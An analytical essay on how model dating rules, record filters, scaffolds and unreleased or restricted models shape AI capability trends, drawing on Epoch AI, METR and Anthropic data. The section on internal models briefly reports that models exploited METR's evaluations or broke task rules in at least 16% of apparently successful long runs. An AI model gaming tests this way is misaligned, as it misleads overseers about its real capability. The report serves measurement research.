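The Epoch Capabilities Index has a rule for deciding which results belong to the same model. Many current models let the user choose a reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works on a problem before answering, and testers often try several settings. Epoch AI's records keep these apart with identifiers such as gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07_medium, which combines a name, a date and an effort setting. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* describes how such records become one index score:

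1. Epoch AI puts each benchmark on a scale from 0 to 1, adjusting for lucky guesses and for known errors in the questions.
2. It groups the results of models that have the same name and the same release day.
3. Within each group, it keeps the highest score on each benchmark, whichever effort setting or hosting company produced it.
4. It drops any model with scores on fewer than four benchmarks, then fits the index to the rest.

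Suppose a model scores 40% at low effort and 55% at high effort on one benchmark, but 70% at low effort and 66% at high effort on another. Epoch AI would use the higher score on each, 55% and 70%. No single setting produced both scores, but a user could have obtained either by choosing the right setting. This fits Epoch AI's aim of capturing the upper end of what each model can do.

The release-day condition prevents the GPT-4 mistake. It keeps the March and June versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro separate, for example, so the later version can't raise the earlier one's score. A table that Epoch AI published with its analysis of GPT-4's lead has separate columns for the version's release date and the publication date. Taking the highest score also keeps a badly configured host from lowering a model's score if another host's result is available.

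However, the rule relies on labels, so it can't detect a mislabeled result. Epoch AI dates Gemini 3 Pro Preview to November 18, 2025. On March 9, 2026, Google redirected gemini-3-pro-preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. If someone had run a test using the old name after that date and recorded the result under it, the rule would have merged the newer model's score into the older model's entry.

Taking the highest of several results also favours models that testers have tried at more settings. Even if four settings were equally good, chance would put the best result about one standard error above the true average. Epoch AI's standard error for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, was 3 percentage points. A model tested at four settings could therefore score about 3 points higher on such a benchmark than an equally good model tested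 at one. Older models had no effort settings, so this bias probably makes the index rise slightly too fast, and averaging over many benchmarks doesn't remove the bias.

The rule also sets no limit on when a model can be tested. If someone writes better software around a model a year after its release, and this raises its benchmark score, the higher score is still assigned to the original release date.

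### Better tools for an old model

A model's score also depends on its prompt, scaffold and computing budget. Chen and colleagues found that asking the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy on prime numbers from 59.6% to 84.0%. Only 10% of the June snapshot's programs passed an online judge's tests, mostly because it surrounded the code with formatting marks. When the researchers removed everything except the code, 70% passed. Epoch AI measured 55% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with the 65% Anthropic reported, and attributes the gap to differences in evaluation settings.

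Time horizons depend on the scaffold too. METR ran the same five models on its original tasks with both its old software, Vivaria, and its new software, Inspect. With Inspect, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and o3's fell from 94 to 78. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164, although its task scores did not differ significantly between the two. GPT-4o's change is about 0.6 doublings, or four months of progress at METR's original rate.

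The amount of computing a model uses can matter as much. The preview of o3 scored almost 12 percentage points higher on ARC Prize's puzzles when it used 172 times as much computing.

A model might have a horizon of 60 minutes at release, and a better scaffold might raise it to 90 minutes a year later. Charts normally plot the new score at the model's release date. Whether that is correct depends on what the date is meant to represent.

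The release date is right if the date is meant to mark when the capability was latent in the model. The weights haven't changed, so whatever the new scaffold brings out was already there, and the original measurement of 60 minutes was too low. Using the release date suits the study of progress in training. It also suits decisions about publishing weights, because developers can't stop others from building better tools for a model once its weights are public. A regulator who relied on the score from release day would underestimate the capability the developer had released.

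If the date marks when anyone could first have used the capability, the release date is a year too early for the 90-minute score. An employer couldn't have assigned the 90-minute tasks in the first year, because the necessary software didn't exist. The chart should then keep the 60-minute score at the release date and add the 90-minute score a year later. But at METR's original doubling time of about seven months, the frontier would have risen from 60 minutes to about 200 by then, so a chart limited to frontier models would leave out the second point. If the date is defined this way, later improvements to old models would rarely affect a frontier trend.

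The readings differ only when the improvement required something that wasn't available at release. Researchers had published step-by-step prompting before OpenAI released GPT-4, and anyone could have deleted the formatting marks around a program, so those gains belong at the release date on either reading. The readings do differ on gains from a scaffold that took another year of research or that a later model helped to write.

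The choice also affects what the slope measures. Testing every model with today's tools and plotting the scores at the release dates shows how much the models themselves improved. Using each model's original score also counts improvements in tools, which is closer to what users experienced. Many charts mix the two because their makers retest only the models that are still available. Chart makers could show this by publishing the test date and the version of the tools beside each release date.

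### Early checkpoints

Tests before release have the opposite problem, since the score may come from an older version than the one the public receives. For example, METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. If the developer improved the model after the test, plotting the checkpoint's score at the release date understates the released model's capability. The score can also be too high, because later training may make a model refuse more requests or answer more briefly.

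A few days of further training may change very little, but outsiders can't check this unless they test both versions. Abraham and Bucknall describe a partial solution in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7, which specifies that the evaluations used the final released snapshot. Even in that report, some scores for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal snapshots, some with safeguards removed. The highest score helps in judging risk because it suggests what the model might do if someone got around its safeguards. But a trend chart that used this score would credit the released model with a result that may come from a version the public never received.

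## Which models count as the frontier on a given date

To pick the frontier models for a trend, a chart maker usually sorts all the models by release date and keeps each one that scores higher than every earlier model. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes this filter as the default in earlier analyses by both Epoch AI and METR. In symbols, model i stays in the trend if

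y_i > max(y_j) over all models j with t_j < t_i

where y is a model's score and t its release date. The date therefore decides whether a model is in the trend at all, as well as where its point goes.

### Records that depend on a date

The filter can hide a dating error in a stand-in model. METR used davinci-002 as a stand-in for GPT-3. If METR had plotted it at davinci-002's 2023 release date, the filter would have removed it for scoring below GPT-4. The trend would have lost a point, with no visible sign of the error on the chart.

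Something similar happened to the GPT-3.5 point when Epoch AI published a table of METR's scores alongside its own index. The table gives davinci-002 GPT-3's 2020 date but dates gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to September 18, 2023. With those dates, the record goes straight from 9 seconds in May 2020 to 5.4 minutes in March 2023, an average of one doubling every 198 days. If the GPT-3.5 point is instead placed at March 2022, as on METR's chart, the same period splits into a slow stretch with a doubling every 328 days and a fast one with a doubling every 115 days. The speed-up in 2022 therefore appears with METR's dates but not with those in Epoch AI's table.

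Rivals often release models within days of each other, so the order of release can determine which models count as the frontier. In the same table, Claude Opus 4.1 held the record for two days. Anthropic released it on August 5, 2025, with a horizon of 114 minutes, and GPT-5 followed on August 7 with 137 minutes. If Anthropic had waited until August 8, Claude Opus 4.1 would not be in the trend, even with the same score.

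The first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro came almost as close to dropping out of the index's list of records. Epoch AI's comparison of US and Chinese models gives two dates for it, March 25 and April 9, 2025, and another of its tables gives March 31. Gemini 2.5 Pro stays on the list because all three dates are before o3's date of April 16, but the latest is only a week before.

Some models also set records by margins too small to mean much. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points on the index, and its 90% interval is 3.6 points wide. A looser filter that also accepts models just behind the frontier, such as the four in METR's 2025 paper, depends less on release order and luck, but it requires a decision about how close a model must be.

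A record filter also hides periods without progress. In Epoch AI's index data from September 1, 2026, Claude Fable 5 set the last record, with a score of 162.5, when it was released on June 9. By August 13, the latest release date in the table, no model had beaten it, while the fitted trend had risen to 164.5. The gap is well within the trend's prediction interval, so it isn't evidence of a slowdown. But the two months without a record don't affect the fitted line, because the fit excludes models that didn't set a record.

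### Models tested late or never

The filter can select only models that someone has tested. METR warns readers not to treat its results as "a complete record of the most capable models". It has limited staff time and prioritizes evaluations that inform assessments of risks from autonomous AI. In May 2026 it listed three recent models without time horizons: Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. The Pro version of GPT-5.5 held the record on Epoch AI's index at the time.

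A missing score can only make the record too low. If the missing scores are from recent models, the end of the trend is too low and growth looks slower than it was. The effect of a gap in the middle of the trend depends on the points around it.

Testing a model late can change which models count as the frontier on an earlier date. METR added GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to its page on November 19, 2025, the day of its release. Google had released Gemini 3 Pro a day earlier, but METR didn't add it until February 3, 2026. For those 76 days, nobody could tell from METR's chart whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had set a record when it came out. A forecast made in December could therefore use a different set of frontier models for the same months than one made in February.

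### How analysts look for a change of pace

METR's early claims of a speed-up were cautious. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) described the seven-month doubling as "possibly accelerating to every 4 months in 2024". METR has mostly checked for acceleration by fitting separate trends from different starting years. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) did the same with METR's data and found a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023, close to METR's own 131. The weakness of this approach is that the analyst picks the starting year, perhaps after looking at the chart.

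The alternative is to let the data choose the date of the change, called a breakpoint. Epoch AI did this for its index with 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, of which 17 set records. It fitted two straight segments that meet at the breakpoint τ:

y = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

The slope is b before the date τ and b + c after it. Epoch AI tried 5,000 values of τ and kept the one with the smallest total squared error, April 8, 2024. The index's frontier rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and by 15.5 points per year after it, 1.85 times as fast.

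Two segments always fit at least as well as one line, since they include the single line as a special case (c = 0). To test whether the improvement justified the extra parameters, Epoch AI compared the fits by AIC and BIC, two scores that add a penalty for each parameter and are better when lower. AIC fell from 48.8 for the single line to 43.6 for two segments, and BIC fell from 50.4 to 47.0. In 2,000 random resamplings of the record-setting models, the two-segment fit had the better AIC 90% of the time and the better BIC about 80%.

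There is fairly good evidence that progress sped up, but much weaker evidence about when. The 90% interval for the breakpoint runs from March 17, 2023 to August 19, 2024, and the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times. The same method found a smaller acceleration of 40% in METR's horizons, in October 2024.

The whole interval for the index comes before September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI still linked the acceleration to reasoning models. The shape of the fitted line may partly explain the mismatch. Its two segments have to meet, so the line can't jump, and the closest fit to a sudden rise in late 2024 is a line that steepens earlier.

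### A misdated model near the break

One of the 17 records in that study almost certainly had the wrong date. Epoch AI's table lists Gemini 1.5 Pro once, with a score of 132.3 and a date of May 24, 2024, less than seven weeks after the breakpoint. Epoch's later table splits the model into a May version (127.2) and a September version (132.7). The single entry had combined the May version's date with a score for the September version.

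Moving Gemini 1.5 Pro's score to September 24, 2024 changes which models set records. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June with 130.0 points, did not count as a record while Gemini was misdated, and now enters the list. Gemini 1.5 Pro drops out because o1-mini had scored 136.4 twelve days before the September version came out. The list still has 17 entries.

Refitting Epoch AI's model to the table as published reproduces its breakpoint slopes and AIC values. With the corrected list, the results are:

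| | Dates as published | Gemini 1.5 Pro moved to September |
|---|---|---|
| Best breakpoint | April 8, 2024 | May 13, 2024 |
| Points per year before | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| Points per year after | 15.5 | 16.3 |
| Speed-up | 1.85 times | 1.98 times |
| AIC advantage over a single line | 5.2 | 6.5 |

The correction moves the break by five weeks and slightly strengthens the case for it, because the misplaced score had made a slow period before the reasoning models look less slow. The new breakpoint falls on the release date of GPT-4o, but its exact day means very little, because with so few data points the best breakpoint can easily fall on or near one of them.

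### Testing acceleration by prediction

A curve that fits past data well may still predict poorly, so Epoch AI's April 2026 study compared curves by how well they predicted scores left out of the fitting. It used four measures of capability: the index, the logarithm of METR's horizons, a mathematics index built from several benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark that allows five attempts and no outside tools.

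Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a single straight line, another had separate lines for reasoning models and all other models, and a third allowed one breakpoint. The other five bent upwards, the most extreme being a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. Epoch AI tested each curve by fitting it to the early data and measuring its error in predicting the next six months, then repeating this with one more observation each time.

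Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures. Across those three, the pair of separate lines did best, with a one-off jump for reasoning models followed by growth two to three times as fast as before. Several of the upward-bending curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the exact growth rate remained uncertain. On the fourth, WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best, possibly because developers had not trained models for its unusual restrictions. But the benchmark also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably.

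The three measures that accelerated consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and developers can train models on the results. Epoch AI cautions that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. The test also favored the pair of lines over the other curves, because the researchers knew before they ran it which models were reasoning models and that the distinction mattered.

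The study repeated its analysis using only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. It also tried two daily series. One carries the current record forward until a new model beats it, and the other draws a straight line between records so that more frequent releases don't look like faster progress. The main conclusions held in all three analyses. The study also tested how much the result depends on any one model by removing each in turn and checking whether a different curve fit best. It never tested the effect of changing a model's date.

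### How much the later estimate depends on dates

Epoch AI updated the comparison with index data from September 1, 2026. The frontier had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for other models. The first rate comes from a line through 13 record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, and the second from a line through 10 others, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

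The two lines overlap in time because five of the ten other models came out after o1-mini. Each of those five was the best available model without reasoning, but not the best overall. Without them, the slope would be only 2.3 points a year. Epoch AI's grouping therefore makes the speed-up look smaller than a single list of records would.

The next table shows the results of rerunning the filter after changing a model's date. The first row matches Epoch AI's published rates. The other rows use Epoch AI's method and data with altered dates, except the last, which drops a model instead.

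| Change | Reasoning models, points per year | Other models, points per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| o3 dated to its announcement, December 20, 2024 | 13.1 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| o1 dated to its announcement, September 12, 2024 | 12.4 | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| Both announcement dates | 11.1 | 6.4 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4 dated to the end of training, mid-August 2022 | 14.2 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4 left out | 14.2 | 10.8 | 1.3 |

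Moving o3 removes Gemini 2.5 Pro from the fit, because Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer sets a record on its release in March 2025. Nearly all of the fall in the slope comes from o3's new position, since the slope would be 13.2 even with Gemini 2.5 Pro still included.

Moving o1 to its announcement date has a larger effect, because o1 is closer to the start of the line. That is also o1-mini's release date, so o1 replaces o1-mini as the first record, and the line starts six points higher. The date change alone lowers the slope to 13.1, and dropping o1-mini lowers it further to 12.4.

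These scores belong to the models released later, so neither announcement date is right for them. But a chart maker who consistently used announcement dates would get a growth rate about a fifth lower from the same scores.

GPT-4 matters even more. It came out 352 days before the next record, Claude 3 Opus, which beat it by only 0.3 points, and that long flat stretch keeps the slope for non-reasoning models low. The ratio of 1.3 without GPT-4 is not a fair estimate of the speed-up, because leaving it out discards evidence that no model surpassed it for almost a year. Still, the line for reasoning models is steeper in every row, so the dates affect the estimated size of the acceleration much more than whether there was one.

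### Lags between groups of models

Readers also use release dates to compare groups, such as open-weight models with closed ones or Chinese models with American ones. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives a simple definition of the lag:

lag = D − T

D is the release date of the trailing model, and T is the earliest date on which a model from the leading group had an equal or higher score. An error in either date directly affects the answer, whereas a regression spreads the error over many points.

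Epoch AI's latest general estimate, from May 2026, is that open-weight models trail closed ones by four months, or 8 points on the index. Its October 2025 estimate was three months. For the May estimate, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from January 1 to May 28 and found the last date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it scored higher than the best overall model in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. The lag would have been six months if the open-weight model had needed a higher central score.

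The lag seems to be longer in some areas. An October 2026 finding listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), used the institute's own cybersecurity tests in July and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found lags of eight to ten months on those with secret questions and four to six on public ones. Epoch AI acknowledges that its four-month estimate may be too short because its index uses mostly public results.

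Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged US models by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. It treated scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag of three or four months for open-weight models is based on the 5% rule instead, so the two figures can't be compared directly, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models had open weights.

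Whether a model is dated by its announcement or its public release can matter as much as the rule for deciding which models count as the frontier. On the September 2026 index, the first open-weight model to score above o3 was Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which Epoch AI dates to January 27, 2026. Open-weight developers therefore took 286 days to pass o3 counting from its public release, or 403 days counting from its announcement. Epoch AI's table comparing open and closed models records both dates for o3.

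By the formula above, Kimi K2.5's lag was 173 days rather than 286. Its score of 148.2 was also above o3-pro's, and the first closed model to reach that level was GPT-5, in August 2025, so o3's date has no effect on the lag. *How far behind are open models?* explains that a similar result, about ten months for Kimi K2.5 on one benchmark, arises because a new open-weight model is credited with every gap it closes, including old ones that earlier open-weight models had failed to close. The post also rejects comparisons where an untested model would probably have changed the answer, since a missing closed model makes T too late and the lag too short.

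The release date of an open-weight model can also be ambiguous, because developers sometimes sell access to a model before they publish its weights. Epoch AI dates Moonshot's Kimi K3 to July 16, 2026, when Moonshot launched it on its own service. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that Moonshot published the weights on July 27. The first closed model with a higher index score was GPT-5.4 Pro, released on March 5, so Kimi K3 lagged it by 133 days if dated by its hosted launch and 144 if dated by its weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai also held back the weights of GLM-5.3, for two weeks of safety evaluation with security partners.

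The right date depends on the comparison. Kimi K3's hosted launch is the natural date for comparing Chinese and US developers, since both sell access to models on their own computers. AISI wants to know how long defenders have before attackers can run a similar model unmonitored. That period begins when defenders can use the closed model, so counting from an announcement without access would overstate their preparation time. It ends when the similar model's weights are public, and AISI waited for Kimi K3's weights before testing the model.

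## Models that are unreleased or open only to a few

Developers can finish a model and keep it for their own staff, or give access only to users they select. A chart of public models then shows that model's capability late or not at all.

### How release lag affects the slope

The release lag is the time between a model's completion inside the developer and its release date. Let c be the completion date and L the lag, so that the release date is r = c + L. Suppose that capability, y, rises steadily with the completion date:

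y = a + b·c

If every model has the same lag, then c = r − L and

y = (a − bL) + b·r

The slope is still b because all the dates move equally, but the chart's line is exactly L later than a line through the completion dates would be. A forecast from the chart of when a developer will have the capability is therefore late by L.

Now suppose the lag changes by g years for every year of development, so that L = L₀ + g·c. The release date becomes r = L₀ + (1 + g)·c, and the slope measured against release dates is

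b / (1 + g)

If the lag shrinks from seven months to two over three years of development, g is −5/36, or about −0.14. The public then sees 36 months of progress in 31 months, so the measured slope is 1.16 times the true one, and a true doubling time of 207 days appears to be 178 days. If the lag instead grows from two months to seven, the same progress takes 41 months to appear and looks 12% slower.

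A lag can't shrink below zero, which limits how much a shrinking lag can distort a long trend. Eliminating a seven-month lag over six years of development raises the measured slope by 11%. Eliminating it over one year makes that year's progress look 2.4 times as fast, because twelve months of work is released in five months. On a short trend, a change in release policy can therefore look just like a temporary speedup in research. Once the lag stops changing, the measured slope returns to b.

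### The lags on record

The next table gives the earliest public evidence that each of four models existed, and the date its developer opened it to outsiders.

| Model | Earliest evidence that it existed | Opened to outsiders | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full model | Announcement, February 14, 2019 | November 5, 2019 | At least 8.7 months |
| GPT-4 | End of training, August 2022 | March 14, 2023 | 6.4 to 7.4 months |
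| GPT-4.5 | METR received an early checkpoint a week before release | February 27, 2025 | At least a week |
| Claude Mythos Preview | METR tested an early version in March 2026 | April 7, 2026, to selected partners | At least a week |

All the lags except GPT-4's are minimums, because a model has to exist before its developer can announce it or an evaluator can test it. The table omits o3 because its announced and released versions were different models. Nobody can estimate g from four models by two developers when three of the lags could be much longer than shown.

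METR has also compared developers' internal models with public ones. For its Frontier Risk Report, which covered February 16 to March 16, 2026, METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR estimated that the best public models had time horizons of about 12 hours at 50% success and 1.5 hours at 80%. It judged that the internal models' horizons were probably 16 hours or more at 50% and 3 to 4 hours at 80%.

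The 80% figures are more useful here because "16 hours or more" has no upper limit. By these figures, internal models were 1 to 1.4 doublings ahead, or about three and a half to five months of progress at one doubling every 110 days. This is the gap in capability at one moment, not the lag of any particular model. Cheating makes the estimate somewhat uncertain. METR found that the model had exploited the evaluation or otherwise broken its rules in at least 16% of the apparently successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours.

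### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic opened Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners on April 7, 2026, and did not then plan a general release. METR had tested an early version in March and estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more, the most METR's tasks could then measure. METR published the result on May 8, on a page it describes as covering "public frontier language models". Its policy is to publish once a model is public, so it evidently considered the restricted release public enough to publish the result.

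Other estimates of the model's horizon are based on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI includes Anthropic's internal benchmarks as well as external ones, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public index. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* used the relationship between index scores and METR's horizons to predict 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* used a different conversion and got 87 hours. Both estimates are far above METR's 16-hour limit.

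Anthropic reported how much the model steepened its AECI trend, and the result depended on the choice of breakpoint. With a breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points per year, or 1.86 times. With a breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.6, released on February 5, 2026, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points per year, or 4.3 times. The 67.4-point rate covers only the 61 days between two models, so it depends on a single score and a single pair of dates.

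Those dates follow the release rule, but Anthropic's staff had access to the model earlier. The company's *When AI builds itself* marks Mythos Preview twice on a chart of code contributed per employee, once at internal access and once at release. If an analyst moved only Mythos Preview to its internal date, the time between it and its predecessors would shrink and the estimated growth rate would rise sharply. The next table shows the effect for assumed lags of three and six weeks. The figures are rough because they hold the fitted rise in score constant and rescale Anthropic's two slopes.

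| Dates used | Points per year since Opus 4.5 | Points per year since Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Release dates for all three models | 28.8 | 67.4 |
| Mythos Preview three weeks earlier | 34 | 103 |
| Mythos Preview six weeks earlier | 42 | 216 |
| Mythos Preview six weeks earlier, both Opus models three weeks earlier | 34 | 103 |
| All three models six weeks earlier | 28.8 | 67.4 |

The rate of 216 points per year is an artefact of assuming that Anthropic's staff first got Opus 4.6 on the same day as customers, which is very unlikely. If all three models are dated by when staff first got them, the growth rate changes only if the lag between internal access and release differs between models. Anthropic may well have taken longer to release Mythos Preview than the Opus models because Mythos Preview can find and exploit security flaws. In that case, internal dates would show somewhat faster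 growth than release dates, as in the fourth row, but much slower growth than in the third row.

If Anthropic had waited about five more months to disclose Mythos Preview, the jump would have been hidden altogether. In April, Anthropic put the model 5.8 points above the line through its earlier models, and that line was then rising 13.6 points per year. At that rate, the line would have risen 5.8 points by September, and the same model would have been on the old trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* found a larger lead on an index built from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

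The AECI figures also change from one announcement to the next. Anthropic calculated the score of Claude Opus 4.8 from 11 evaluations instead of the earlier 25, and *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* reports that the older models' scores had all changed slightly. Growth rates from different versions of the scale should therefore not be divided by one another.

### Whether a restricted model can hold the record

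Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 for general use. It scored well below Mythos Preview and one point above the line through the earlier models, a difference within the margin of error. On a chart that includes restricted releases, Opus 4.7 is not a record, so it is left out of the frontier trend, which ends with the jump to Mythos Preview. On a chart of models that anyone can use, Opus 4.7 is the new record and growth continues at its old pace. Both charts would be accurate, but only the first would show an acceleration in April.

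The same question applies to Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google had opened only to selected users. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, reported that the model took first place on the firm's index on October 28, nine points above its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. The date and the score are both public, and the score comes from an independent tester. Carbon therefore belongs in a trend that tracks what Google was able to build, but not in one that tracks what a company choosing a model could buy that day.

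### METR's assessment of Anthropic

An unreleased model has no public date or score unless its developer discloses them. Anthropic disclosed some of this information for METR's assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, the company shared its unreleased models' benchmark results and internal measurements from training, and made its researchers available to METR. METR also examined data on computing and staff, and interviewed roughly 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR did not run the unreleased models itself.

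According to METR figures reported in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), AECI scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Lorica reports that the estimate fell to 1.4 when other developers' models were included.

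The drop to 1.4 plausibly reflects a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic before late 2025, noted by METR, which makes the later rise look larger. Other developers' models would fill in that stretch and raise the earlier slope. Anthropic could supply scores only for its own unreleased models, so if rivals had comparable models in October 2026, a frontier combining Anthropic's internal models with everyone else's public ones would be too low at the end.

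Accounts of the assessment disagree about the baseline. Brinsa dates the earlier period from March 2024 to October 2025. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) compares the latest year with the twelve months before it, and *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026) compares it with the pace "a year ago". A shorter baseline would give more weight to the slow stretch. According to Epoch AI, the public index sped up by 90% at about the time the longer baseline starts, so a doubling since then would come on top of an already faster pace.

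METR based its overall judgment of "about twice as fast" partly on AECI and partly on evidence it could not publish. Under the terms of access, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe where redactions mattered, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR says readers still have to trust its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

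### One jump or a faster trend

Mowshowitz accepts a milder reading of the public models alone, in which progress took a single step at Mythos Preview and continued at the same rate as before. A larger model would be a natural cause of such a step. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may have increased its training compute faster than usual, in which case later models would return to a slower trend. Anthropic credited the gain to advances by its human researchers. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a digest of what Anthropic published about the model, adds that the slope reflects the work that went into Mythos Preview, not what the model then contributed to its successors.

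The unreleased models are the main evidence that the acceleration was not a single step, because they continue the steep rise after Mythos Preview. With them included, METR estimates a speed-up of 1.9 times, up from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance, but gives other factors a larger role in late 2025.

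A trend can both jump and become steeper. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with a step at Mythos Preview and let the slope change as well. The later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times when the steeper section started ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for the model to affect research. On this reading, some of METR's near-doubling comes from the step, and the continuing acceleration is smaller but still large. dprkay used Claude to make the charts and warned that the error bars are wide enough for the whole pattern to be noise.

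In the refits, a line through the Opus models alone, without the larger Mythos family, rose at 34.8 points per year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. This is odd because the smaller models can't keep gaining on the larger ones for long without overtaking them. dprkay suggests that Anthropic was training its Opus models on the outputs of Mythos models, which would help them catch up. If so, a line through the Opus models alone overstates how fast Anthropic's frontier was moving.

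### Whether mixed dates create the acceleration

According to Brinsa, METR dated each unreleased model to the day it became available to most Anthropic employees. That is a sensible date for a model with no release. But if the released models on the chart are dated by their public release, the dating rule changes near the chart's right-hand end, and that change alone can make the line steeper.

Suppose the capabilities of Anthropic's models grow at a constant rate and its staff always get a model two months before the public. A model released in October 2025 reached staff in August. If a chart plots that model at its public release date and ends with an internal model that reached staff in October 2026, it shows 14 months of progress over 12 months, and growth looks 1.17 times as fast as it was. With a lag of L months, switching from public to internal dates multiplies the apparent growth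 over that year by (12 + L)/12.

The lag would have to be nearly 11 months to produce a ratio of 1.9 in this way. No documented Anthropic lag is close to that long, and the company could hardly have released so many models in 2026 if each had waited 11 months. The objection is stronger against the lower estimates. A lag of about five months would fully account for the ratio of 1.4 found with all developers included, and one of five weeks would account for the 1.1 at the bottom of METR's range.

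It isn't certain that the chart switches rules. Brinsa says that unreleased models are dated by when staff got access, and that this puts them on the same timeline as released models. That is consistent with dating the released models by either public release or staff access. dprkay noticed that two of the internal models, Model 2 and Model 3 Early, have the same dates as public models, and took each matching pair to be different versions of the same underlying model. Staff may have received the internal version on the day the public got the other. Or METR may have dated both versions by when staff first had them, in which case the chart would mix the two rules less.

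Within each pair, the internal version scores 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. At 29 points per year, that is about three weeks of progress. So even with identical dates, adding internal versions to the end of a series of public ones raises the last scores slightly. Scoring an early checkpoint without the restrictions of a released product has a similar effect.

The variations in METR's estimate that Brinsa and Lorica describe concern the scores, the difficulty of the tasks and the set of developers, and none changes a date. A direct check would be to date every Anthropic model by staff access and fit the trend again, then repeat the fit with only the released models, using their release dates. Anthropic has all the dates needed, and publishing those for released models would tell competitors little about how it trains.

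Small date errors matter here because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold based on the pace of progress. It is met when the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already met it.

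If the last model in a one-year period is dated 18 days earlier, the same rise in scores fits into 347 days instead of 365, and a ratio of 1.9 becomes 2.0. A decision this important should not depend on such a small difference, and with METR's wider evidence it does not have to. Still, the example shows why a threshold on a growth rate needs a written dating rule.

The date a model crossed a threshold can be uncertain by months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on July 15. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It published this view on November 5, sixteen weeks after July 15. In its public report in August, Anthropic had written that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by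 a factor of two.

### What a forecast date means

Kwa and colleagues (2025) forecast that AI models will reach a one-month time horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They extended a line through the dates on which developers announced their models, so the forecast is for when the public will learn of a model that can do month-long tasks. A developer will have such a model earlier, and the lag before release may differ from past lags.

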